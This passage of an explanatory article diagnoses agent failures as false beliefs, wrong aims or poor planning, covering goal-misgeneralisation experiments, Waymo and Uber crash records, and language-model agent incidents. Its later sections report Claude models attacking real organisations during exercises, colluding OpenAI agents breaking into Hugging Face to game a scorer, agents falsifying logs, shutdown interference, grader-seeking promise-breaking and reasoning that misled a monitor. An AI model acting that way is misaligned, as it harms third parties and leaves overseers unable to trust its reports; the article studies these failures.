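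2. The agent could achieve the intended goal there. Armstrong and colleagues come close to testing this on CoinRun. Their method looked at levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and proposed two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. After a person had picked the coin, 100,000 steps of further training raised success from 59.13% to 71.70%. That is 0.05% of the original training, which suggests that most of the necessary skill was already there. The method is proprietary, however, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

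3. A false belief does not explain the choice. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward for apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around, and tested it for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. It may have learned to value shields. But a planner that values only apples would do the same if it predicted that more monsters were coming. If such a planner has a separate world model, the investigator can supply the true prediction and see whether the planner turns to the apples.

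4. A search failure does not explain the choice. A planner trained on the original CoinRun levels might propose only plans that move right, because those always worked. If its predicted cost favours a plan that turns back for the coin, the objective was not what kept it from the coin.

5. The proposed goal predicts new behaviour. Almost any behaviour fits some goal that an observer thinks up afterwards. The passable wall was a good test because "move right" and "move to the wall" predicted different results.

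For a planning agent with readable parts, the three comparisons check the conditions on belief and search. They use a plan that achieves the intended goal as the reference. Only the label "objective error" supports a claim of goal misgeneralisation.

Many agents have no separate world model to inspect. The theorem by Richens and colleagues helps somewhat, because it shows that an agent that competently pursues a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. An agent that could fetch many different objects on request in the new setting would be unlikely to fail because of a false belief about that setting. The CoinRun agent has learned only one task, so this argument does not apply to it.

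### Doubts about the distinction

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) considered the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak. All the examples in the review came from demonstrations, some with crude differences between training and test. Researchers could observe only a system's behaviour, so they could not tell whether it had learned a wrong goal or just a poor rule of thumb.

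Hadshar also doubts that goal and capability failures are easy to tell apart in practice. One system learned to classify photographs of skin lesions from a data set in which malignant lesions often appeared next to a ruler, and it did badly on other photographs. One could call it a competent ruler detector or an incompetent cancer detector. The quick-tuning test gives a partial answer. If a little training on photographs without rulers makes the system accurate, it already had most of the ability and was using it for something else. But "a little" has no agreed limit, and Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional.

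Hadshar gives several possible replies. Today's systems may not pursue goals consistently enough to show the problem clearly, and better tools for reading neural networks may make it easier to identify. It may not matter whether a system represents a wrong goal, as long as it reliably acts as if it had one. This last reply is reasonable for judging how dangerous the behaviour is, but it doesn't help an engineer choose between correcting the objective and correcting the predictions.

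A forum post, *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, objects that the term covers two separate problems and that Ngo and colleagues mix them together. One problem arises in extreme situations that only a very capable agent can reach. The other is that an agent may care about a jumble of things that happened to coincide with the intended target, such as human happiness, during training. The post argues that the word is misleading for both problems, and more so for the second, because an agent that never cared about the target has not generalised it wrongly. If an agent has such a jumble of goals, an investigator who looks for one simple substitute goal, such as "go right", may find none that predicts its behaviour well.

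*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. The agent must act optimally for the training reward in all training settings. In the new settings, it must act optimally for some other reward and very badly for the intended one. This rules out incompetence, but it also excludes an agent that sometimes dies or gets stuck on the way to the right-hand end.

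Friedl and colleagues also separate the real environment from the agent's model of it, so they can tell a false belief from a wrong goal. Suppose an agent learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. It then approves a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to see. If the agent believes the program is probably correct, its answer is honest but mistaken. If it believes there is a bug but approves the program because it predicts the engineer would, it has the wrong goal. The distinction is clear in theory, but applying it requires access to the agent's beliefs, which Friedl and colleagues note may be hidden from its developers.

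If two rewards call for the same best behaviour in every training setting but conflict elsewhere, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof of this covers training methods that aren't biased towards any particular fully capable agent. Real methods are usually biased towards some goals, so the proof shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible but not how likely it is.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

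In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which goals agents learn. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on another object. Each test maze contained two of 24 objects, giving 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young ran every agent 100 times on each pair and recorded which object it reached first.

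They then gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability that the agent prefers object $A$ to object $B$ as

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}} .$$

If three objects have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73% of the time and over the third 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they never had to choose between in training. This test is only moderately demanding, because each object in the remaining pairs had already appeared in other pairs.

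The preferences depended on the whole course of training. Agents kept pursuing features of their first object after training on a second object that lacked them, and swapping the order of the two could change the result considerably. An investigator who looks only at the last stage of training could therefore propose the wrong goal.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar maze, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 tests. So we can't safely infer from one experiment which feature another agent will follow.

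Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from the training history alone. Their method simulates how a few hidden variables change as an agent learns to earn reward, then uses those variables to predict its choices. It predicted choices well on an extended set of 298 agents, even for types of training it had not been fitted to. This is a stricter test than finding a goal that fits behaviour already seen, although so far it covers only small mazes. The method also doesn't identify the cause of the choices, because an agent that values red crosses would choose the same objects as one that expects to find reward at them.

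## Reading the cause of a self-driving car crash from its records

Nobody can rerun a street crash with the same traffic, light and pedestrians, so investigators have to infer its cause from logs and official findings. These rarely include the predicted objective values and rejected plans needed for the three comparisons.

In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle for a safety defect sends a report to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes it. For driverless taxis, the repair is usually a software update. Waymo, which operates such taxis, has filed several of these reports since 2024. In six of them, it describes the defect in a few sentences but leaves the cause field blank or marks it as not reported.

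### A towed pickup

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck in the centre turn lane was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit it too. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo (2024) said more definitely in a public statement that the prediction was wrong because the tow truck and pickup persistently faced different directions.

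This suggests that the world model was at fault. Two cars made the same mistake minutes apart in nearly the same situation, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. To confirm that the wrong prediction changed the car's choice of plan, an investigator would need the path the software predicted for the pickup and the scores it computed for slowing down and for driving on, neither of which is public. The diagnosis is still a reasonable inference, because there would have been no evident reason for the car to keep going if the software had predicted that the pickup would be in its way.

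Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. The recall report gives no details of the new software, so outsiders can't check whether it addresses the diagnosed cause.

### A utility pole

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that together made such a collision possible:

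- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The car's perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The low damage score came from the perception system, which is part of the world model. It looks like an objective error, in which the car would have predicted the collision but rated it harmless.

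Suppose hitting the pole should carry a penalty of 100, but the software assigns it 1 and assigns 5 to stopping somewhere else. The car then hits the pole. If the software misclassified the pole as a bush, the fault is in the world model. If it correctly classified the object as a rigid pole and still assigned a penalty of 1, the fault is in the objective. An engineer could find out which by entering the correct description of the object and checking whether the penalty rises. The recall report doesn't include the software's classification of the pole, which an outsider would need to tell the two errors apart.

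The missing road edge is a fault in the world model under either reading. Waymo updated its software to improve the response to poles and updated its map to add hard edges. The collision required all four conditions, so removing any one of them could have prevented it. We therefore can't tell from the success of the two updates together whether the objective was at fault.

A blog commentary, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), suggests that the car could probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over exposed the fault. It also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road testing. Only Waymo's test records could show how this happened.

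### Tempe, second by second

The record of an earlier crash is much fuller. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's logs. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

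| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two paths above | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | None |
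| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path without them. It predicted that unknown objects would stay where they were, and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane.

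These errors were all in the world model. A better search would not have helped during the first four seconds, because braking has no advantage when the lane is predicted to stay clear. The published log does not show how the planner scored its options, so it is not enough to rule out a bad objective, but only a very strange objective would have ranked hitting someone above a short delay.

The predictions probably had another fault besides the lost history. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use a little history, and it still predicted that she would move along the lane. Uber's changes after the crash fit this diagnosis. The revised software keeps an object's history when its label changes and allows for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

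The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (November 2026) describes a more recent collision, in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions and then crashed after something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The car may have similarly lost the instruction when it could no longer see the officer, which may have contributed to the crash. The public account does not confirm this.

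### Would braking have saved her?

The Tempe software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a crash required more than that, the software held back all braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If braking within the limits still couldn't prevent the crash after that second, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually.

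The NTSB's figures allow a rough calculation of how much each fault mattered. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20.0 metres per second. Within its limits, it would have reached full braking after 1.4 seconds, by which time its speed would have been 15.1 metres per second. Its stopping distance would have been

$$20.0\times 1.4-\frac{5\times 1.4^3}{6}+\frac{15.1^2}{2\times 7}\approx 42\ \text{metres}.$$

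A correct prediction at that moment would have left the car plenty of room to stop. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, with about 46 metres left, it could still have stopped just in time.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 22 metres from the pedestrian. If it had started braking at once under the same limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, compared with 39 mph in the crash. Uber later removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and let braking build up four times as fast. With those changes, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The braking rules made the crash worse, but correcting them alone would probably not have prevented it, whereas an early correct prediction would have.

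The braking rules are also hard to classify. Hard braking at 1.2 seconds can't serve as a reference plan, because the rules didn't allow the software to choose it. One could call this a search error because the rules excluded a good plan, or an objective error because Uber gave too much weight to avoiding false alarms. The log doesn't show which label is correct, and the repair is the same for both.

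### The safety driver and the company

The NTSB instead determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because they were distracted by a personal phone. The operator looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The records were more reliable here than the operator's memory. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no such activity, and the streaming provider's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

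The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months before the crash and seldom checked the video of its operators. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber fixed the interference, kept the factory system on and put a second person back in the car.

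None of these faults lies in the car's world model, objective or search. The braking rules relied on a prediction by Uber's designers, not the car, that a person would be watching and would step in. An investigator who examined only the planner would find the wrong path predictions but miss why nothing else stopped the car. Because the faults combined, any of several changes could have prevented the death, so naming the operator as the probable cause does not conflict with finding a world-model error.

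### Replaying a crash in simulation

Engineers usually simulate a crash instead of rerunning it. They reconstruct the road and everyone's movements from the logs, run the original software and check that the simulated car crashes again. They then replace one part and rerun the scene, which makes this a swap test. Playing back the log, as Uber did for the NTSB, only shows what the car recorded and did, so engineers need a simulation to estimate what it would have done with a different part.

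The log is not enough once the new software behaves differently from the recorded drive. If the simulated car brakes earlier, the simulator has to generate sensor data from positions the real car wasn't in at that moment, as well as any reactions from other people.

Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, from September 2018. This version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The result supports the diagnosis, but the software had changed in several ways. To learn which change prevented the collision, Uber would have had to rerun the simulation with each change on its own.

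Volvo, which built the car, simulated how the factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded. It varied the woman's walking speed and angle across 20 versions of the crash. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it could not test whether the factory system would have recognised her in the dark. It also assumed that she kept walking at a constant speed, which matters because the car avoided her by slowing enough for her to walk clear. The real video shows her looking towards the car about a second before impact.

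A simulator can also share the car's errors. If engineers replay the collision with the towed pickup in a simulator that moves vehicles by the same rule the car uses to predict them, the simulated pickup goes where the car expects and the car passes safely. The engineers might then conclude that the planner was fine and the crash was a fluke. They can avoid this mistake by making the simulated pickup follow its recorded path, if the car's sensors recorded that path correctly. If the original software does not crash in the replay, the engineers should suspect the simulator before they conclude that the car was not at fault.

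Independent measurements help to catch such errors. The NTSB's investigators found that the street in Tempe was considerably brighter than it looks on the car's video, where the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Four nights after the crash, police took the same car back to the road, with an officer standing in for her, and the driver could see the officer when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. A simulation built from the video alone would have made the crash look much harder to avoid.

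### School buses and a change in prediction

In 2025, Waymo cars passed school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA described one car that stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove past its extended stop arm, near students who were getting off. An outside observer can't tell whether the car misread the bus, or recognised it and gave too little weight to staying stopped.

In this case, the missing evidence came from the history of software releases. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's software already included a feature meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The fault appeared only after a release on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that change, the software sometimes determined that the waiting car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

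A new prediction method thus triggered the fault, but Waymo fixed it by changing the software's priorities, so that getting out of the way no longer ranks above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing. The original failure was a world-model error if the waiting car was not blocking the bus, because an accurate prediction would have kept the car still, and an objective error if it was, because the car should have stayed anyway. The recall report does not show how often the software's prediction was right. Changing the priorities makes sense in both cases, but any remaining wrong predictions could cause problems in other situations.

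Waymo finished updating its 3,067 affected cars in November 2025, but they kept illegally passing school buses. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began reviewing whether the repair had worked in November 2026, because most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later incidents.

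At least one of these incidents had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

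The record of that exchange suggests that the human assistant gave the software a wrong estimate of the present state. If the software accepted that answer, better priorities would not have helped. To explain the assistant's mistake, investigators would also need to know what the assistant could see. Counting violations before and after an update can show that the problem persists, but not that the original diagnosis was wrong.

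### When the repair covers several causes

Some recall reports leave the cause of a crash open. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes collisions with gates and chains to how its software detected the object or how it responded. The cause could therefore be a wrong picture of the road or a bad decision based on a correct one. The repair was a general software update, which is consistent with either.

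The evidence is slightly better for an incident on a flooded road in April 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on, so it did not simply fail to notice the water. It may still have underestimated the danger, which would be a world-model error, or estimated it correctly and accepted too much risk, which would be an objective error. Knowing the car's estimated chance of getting through would help to distinguish these errors. As an interim repair, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather where they were likely to meet floods on faster roads, which reduces the risk but does not test either explanation.

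A broad repair can leave engineers with little evidence of the cause when it fails, as the freeway incidents of 2026 show. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. In June, Waymo released an update that improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone.

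The problem recurred after the June update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The update was therefore not enough, but these counts don't show whether recognition, priorities or something else was still at fault. Logs from the new incidents could narrow it down. If the software had marked the lane as closed before the car entered it, recognition worked and the priorities or the search become the most likely causes. If it had not, the priorities remain untested, because the software never applied them to a lane it had marked as closed.

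California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide while it worked on a new fix.

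## Language-model agents: false belief, wrong aim or poor planning

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and reads each result before choosing the next. A single network predicts, judges and plans, so there is no separate world model to replace and no list of predicted scores for candidate plans to inspect. An investigator can still change what the model reads and run the agent again.

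Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space, and it deletes a folder of photographs. If it wrongly believed the photographs were backed up, the error was in its world model. If it cared only about how much space it freed, the error was in its objective. If it was willing to delete temporary files instead but never looked for any, the error was in its search. A "belief" here is whatever in the network makes the agent act as if something were true.

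### Changing the prompt instead of a part

The nearest thing to a swap test is to return the agent to the moment before the deletion, change one thing in its prompt, keep everything else fixed and run it many times.

| Suspected fault | Change | Example | What else the change can alter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False belief | Supply the true fact | "The photographs have no backup." | It hints that the user wants to keep them |
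| Wrong aim | Restate the instruction | "Delete only files that nobody needs." | It suggests that somebody needs some of the files |
| Poor planning | Allow more time or more attempts | "List every large folder before you delete anything." | The agent learns new facts and has more chances to find a loophole |

If the agent spares the photographs once the prompt says they have no backup, a false belief is the natural explanation. But an agent that cares only about its score might also spare them, because the sentence sounds like a warning. Two control runs help to separate these explanations. The prompt in one says that the photographs do have a backup, and the prompt in the other mentions the photographs without mentioning backups. If any mention of the photographs is enough for the agent to spare them, the missing fact was not the cause of the failure.

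The effect of restating an instruction is just as hard to interpret. In 2025, researchers disagreed over whether models that had interfered with a shutdown procedure were resisting shutdown or had interpreted finishing the task as the higher priority. Clearer instructions greatly reduced the behaviour in some models but did not settle the dispute.

Running the agent several times shows which plans it can propose. An agent that finds a good plan in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of finding at least one in ten independent attempts. To test whether the agent would also choose the good plan, an investigator can show it the good and bad plans, in both orders, and ask which it would carry out. If it picks the good one, the original failure looks like a search error. If it picks the bad one, the investigator can add what each plan really leads to and ask again. If the agent then changes its answer,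 that suggests a false belief; otherwise, it suggests a wrong aim. This procedure imitates the three comparisons in words, but it gives weaker evidence because a model may not do what it says it would.

Experimenters can also change the world and leave the prompt alone. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents requests such as arranging a dinner for several people in a simulated city. Each request came in a version where the city stayed fixed and another where it changed during the task, for example when the chosen restaurant became unavailable. Performance fell by 70.3% in one kind of changing city and by 79.3% in another. A common failure was not checking for changes, so the agents acted on outdated beliefs. However, a changing city also requires agents to replan. Telling the agent about each change as it happens would show how much of the drop comes from outdated beliefs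 and how much from replanning.

### Varying a belief to reveal an aim

A change of belief can also show an agent's aim. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to study models trained by reinforcement learning, where an automated grader scores the model's outputs. Such a model may learn to do what its developers intend or whatever it believes the grader rewards. The two aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

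The researchers therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and received a coding task it could complete only by using that tool. The last two columns show how often each copy broke the promise. The early and late versions come from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training.

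| What the copy believes | If it serves the leadership | If it serves the grader | Early version | Late version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Keeps the promise | Breaks it | 40% broken | 87% broken |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Breaks the promise | Keeps it | 24% broken | 9% broken |

A model that broke promises out of habit would do so about equally often in both rows. The late version instead followed the grader in both, and much more strongly than the early one. For their other experiments, Højmark and colleagues measure the gap between two rates $R_1$ and $R_2$ in log-odds,

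$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move. On this scale the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

Højmark and colleagues gave each copy its beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, rather than through the prompt. A capable model may recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test, and one model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never how a model responded, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

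An earlier version of the experiment shows that changing one belief can change others. The documents described only one authority's preference, and the models inferred that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership favoured it too. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences blocks this inference.

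To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers think this model had learned its aim less firmly.

They also applied the method to neutral coding-style choices, averaging the results over 14 sets of tasks. As o3's training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader over each of the other authorities, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. A general improvement in absorbing documents is unlikely to explain this, because it should have affected every pair of authorities.

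Training on the documents still changed more than the beliefs it was meant to change. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the same model had before this training, perhaps because so many of the documents were about honesty. This affects the absolute rates more than the difference between the copies. The upward trend comes from a single training run. The method also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

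### Models told that real systems were simulated

In four incidents disclosed in 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic, which develops the models, described three of the incidents in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it changed this diagnosis in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

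In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Good evidence suggests that it held a false belief. It had been told that the exercise was isolated, and it kept describing the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. Many of its training tasks had taken place in simulations, so the assumption had often been correct. Investigators later replayed part of the run with an added line stating that the system was on the public internet. The model never went ahead with its original plan in these replays, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

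The case for recklessness begins with how the model handled evidence that the systems were real. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as a sign that the systems were real. It could recognise the evidence but explained it away or ignored it, and it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

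A more telling result is that the model's behaviour did not change when its stated belief did. Just before the model committed to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without those stronger signs.

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth responded differently:

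| Model | Change to the replay | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning begins by stating that the target is real | Backs off in 100% of replays instead of 5.5% |
| Internal research model | A fictitious company name replaces the real one | Backs off in 0% instead of 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record shows that the company has existed for years | Acts against it in 67% instead of 69% |
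| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbids access | Acts against it in 23% instead of 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbids access | Acts against it in 0% |

The research model's belief that the target was simulated clearly affected its behaviour. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real but assumed it had permission, so facts about permission changed its behaviour and facts about whether the company was real did not. However, the notices don't isolate the effect of belief, because a sentence that forbids access both corrects a false belief and gives an instruction.

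Anthropic concluded that the incidents showed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when doing so could cause harm. It based this on the replays, on questioning the models partway through their runs and on analysis of their internal activity. The internal evidence was weak. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, 19% came with internal signs that the surroundings were real, but the tool used to read those signs can report things that aren't there.

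An agent acting on a false belief can still be reckless. Let $p$ be the probability that the systems are real, $H$ the harm if they are and $B$ the value the agent places on finishing. An agent that weighs these correctly goes ahead only if $pH<B$. At one point Mythos 5 put $p$ at 5%, which justifies going ahead only if finishing is worth more than a twentieth of the harm. That is a high value to place on an exercise. When asked why it was proceeding, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. It also argued that its next step, registering an account, was not itself harmful, so the calculation is only a rough guide to what it valued.

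The three comparisons treat an agent's predictions as independent of what it wants, but the lowered estimate suggests that within one network the aim may shape the belief. If Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation because that belief let it continue, then "false belief" correctly describes its state but not the cause, and it may explain away the next inconvenient fact in the same way.

Poor planning also contributed. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the model's next step. When three of the model's own turns came in between, the reminder stopped it in only 40%. This looks like momentum, where the agent keeps extending its current plan without reconsidering it.

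The research model's original target had shut down during the exercise. When the investigators gave the model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay that began near the shutdown. The command added a missing option but also removed a reason to avoid stopping, so the change tests both the search and the objective. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the testing software prevented it. Giving up would be the obvious reference plan, but a reference plan has to be one the agent could choose, and the fault made this one unavailable.

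These replays share a weakness because they all start partway through runs that already contain the model's own questionable actions, which may make further ones more likely.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR examined their motives in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

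Each agent had to obtain a secret piece of text by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible in 30–40% of the tasks. The agents soon worked out how to produce the text without the flaw, but they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI had not included that check. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

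The conclusion is based on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' private reasoning. The agents' actions fit what they wrote. They already had a way to produce the answers, so stealing them would have been of little use. An agent that coordinated much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when others found no connection to the test. However, its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

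A desire for a high score does not fully explain the agents' behavior, since some risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could only help others, although many of the agents that did so had little left to lose. Another agent abandoned such an experiment because it estimated the risk to its own task at above 20% and the possible benefit at below 5%. METR also found a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, and they may have taken each other's messages as instructions.

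If someone had told the agents that the scorer would not check their methods, they would have lost their main reason to attack Hugging Face. But they could then have submitted their illegitimate answers at once and received full marks, so correcting only this belief would have left them cheating in a way that was harder to notice. The false belief helps to explain why they broke into another company, but they cheated in the first place because they aimed to pass by any means.

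METR could not test this by replaying incidents with altered facts, as Anthropic could, because it had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. It had to infer motives from records instead. It also had only six days on site and relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol was also behind the remaining 5% or so of the agents, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR therefore warns that its account may be too charitable to the agents.

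### How far to trust a model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is the most direct account of an agent's beliefs and aims, but it can be incomplete or misleading. Anthropic says that in July it made stronger claims than it should have about what its models believed, based on what they wrote.

Models can act on a reason they do not write down. In tests designed to reveal whether models attend to graders, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of runs but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. The models therefore took such actions without mentioning a grader in at least 7% of runs.

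Answers to later questions have similar problems. When the investigators asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company, it conceded every time that it had no permission. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that its operators would not read them, and in 13% otherwise. These models' answers depend partly on the question and on who seems to be asking.

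Stated reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to judge that nothing was wrong. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But reasoning helped in the research model's case, where the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm it had done. A monitor should judge actions both with and without the reasoning.

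The agents' reasoning in METR's records is somewhat more credible because they wrote openly about cheating and seemed to assume that the scorer would not read their thoughts. If so, they had less reason to disguise their reasoning. The records of their actions were less reliable than usual because about 7% of the agents had falsified some outputs in their own logs, apparently as small tests.

The best way to check a stated reason is to change it and see whether the action changes. The research model always backed off when its reasoning began with the statement that the target was real, so this belief affected its behaviour. Mythos 5 often wrote that the target might be real and carried on at the same rate, so its stated doubt had little effect. The check is imperfect because a sentence inserted by an investigator may affect the model more than one it would have written itself.

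### Automated diagnosis

When runs are long and involve many agents, it is hard to find the cause of each failure by hand. The 2025 paper that introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, tested whether language models could do it. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the step where the decisive mistake occurred was right 14.2% of the time. An engineer could use these methods to decide where to look first, but they are not accurate enough to assign blame.

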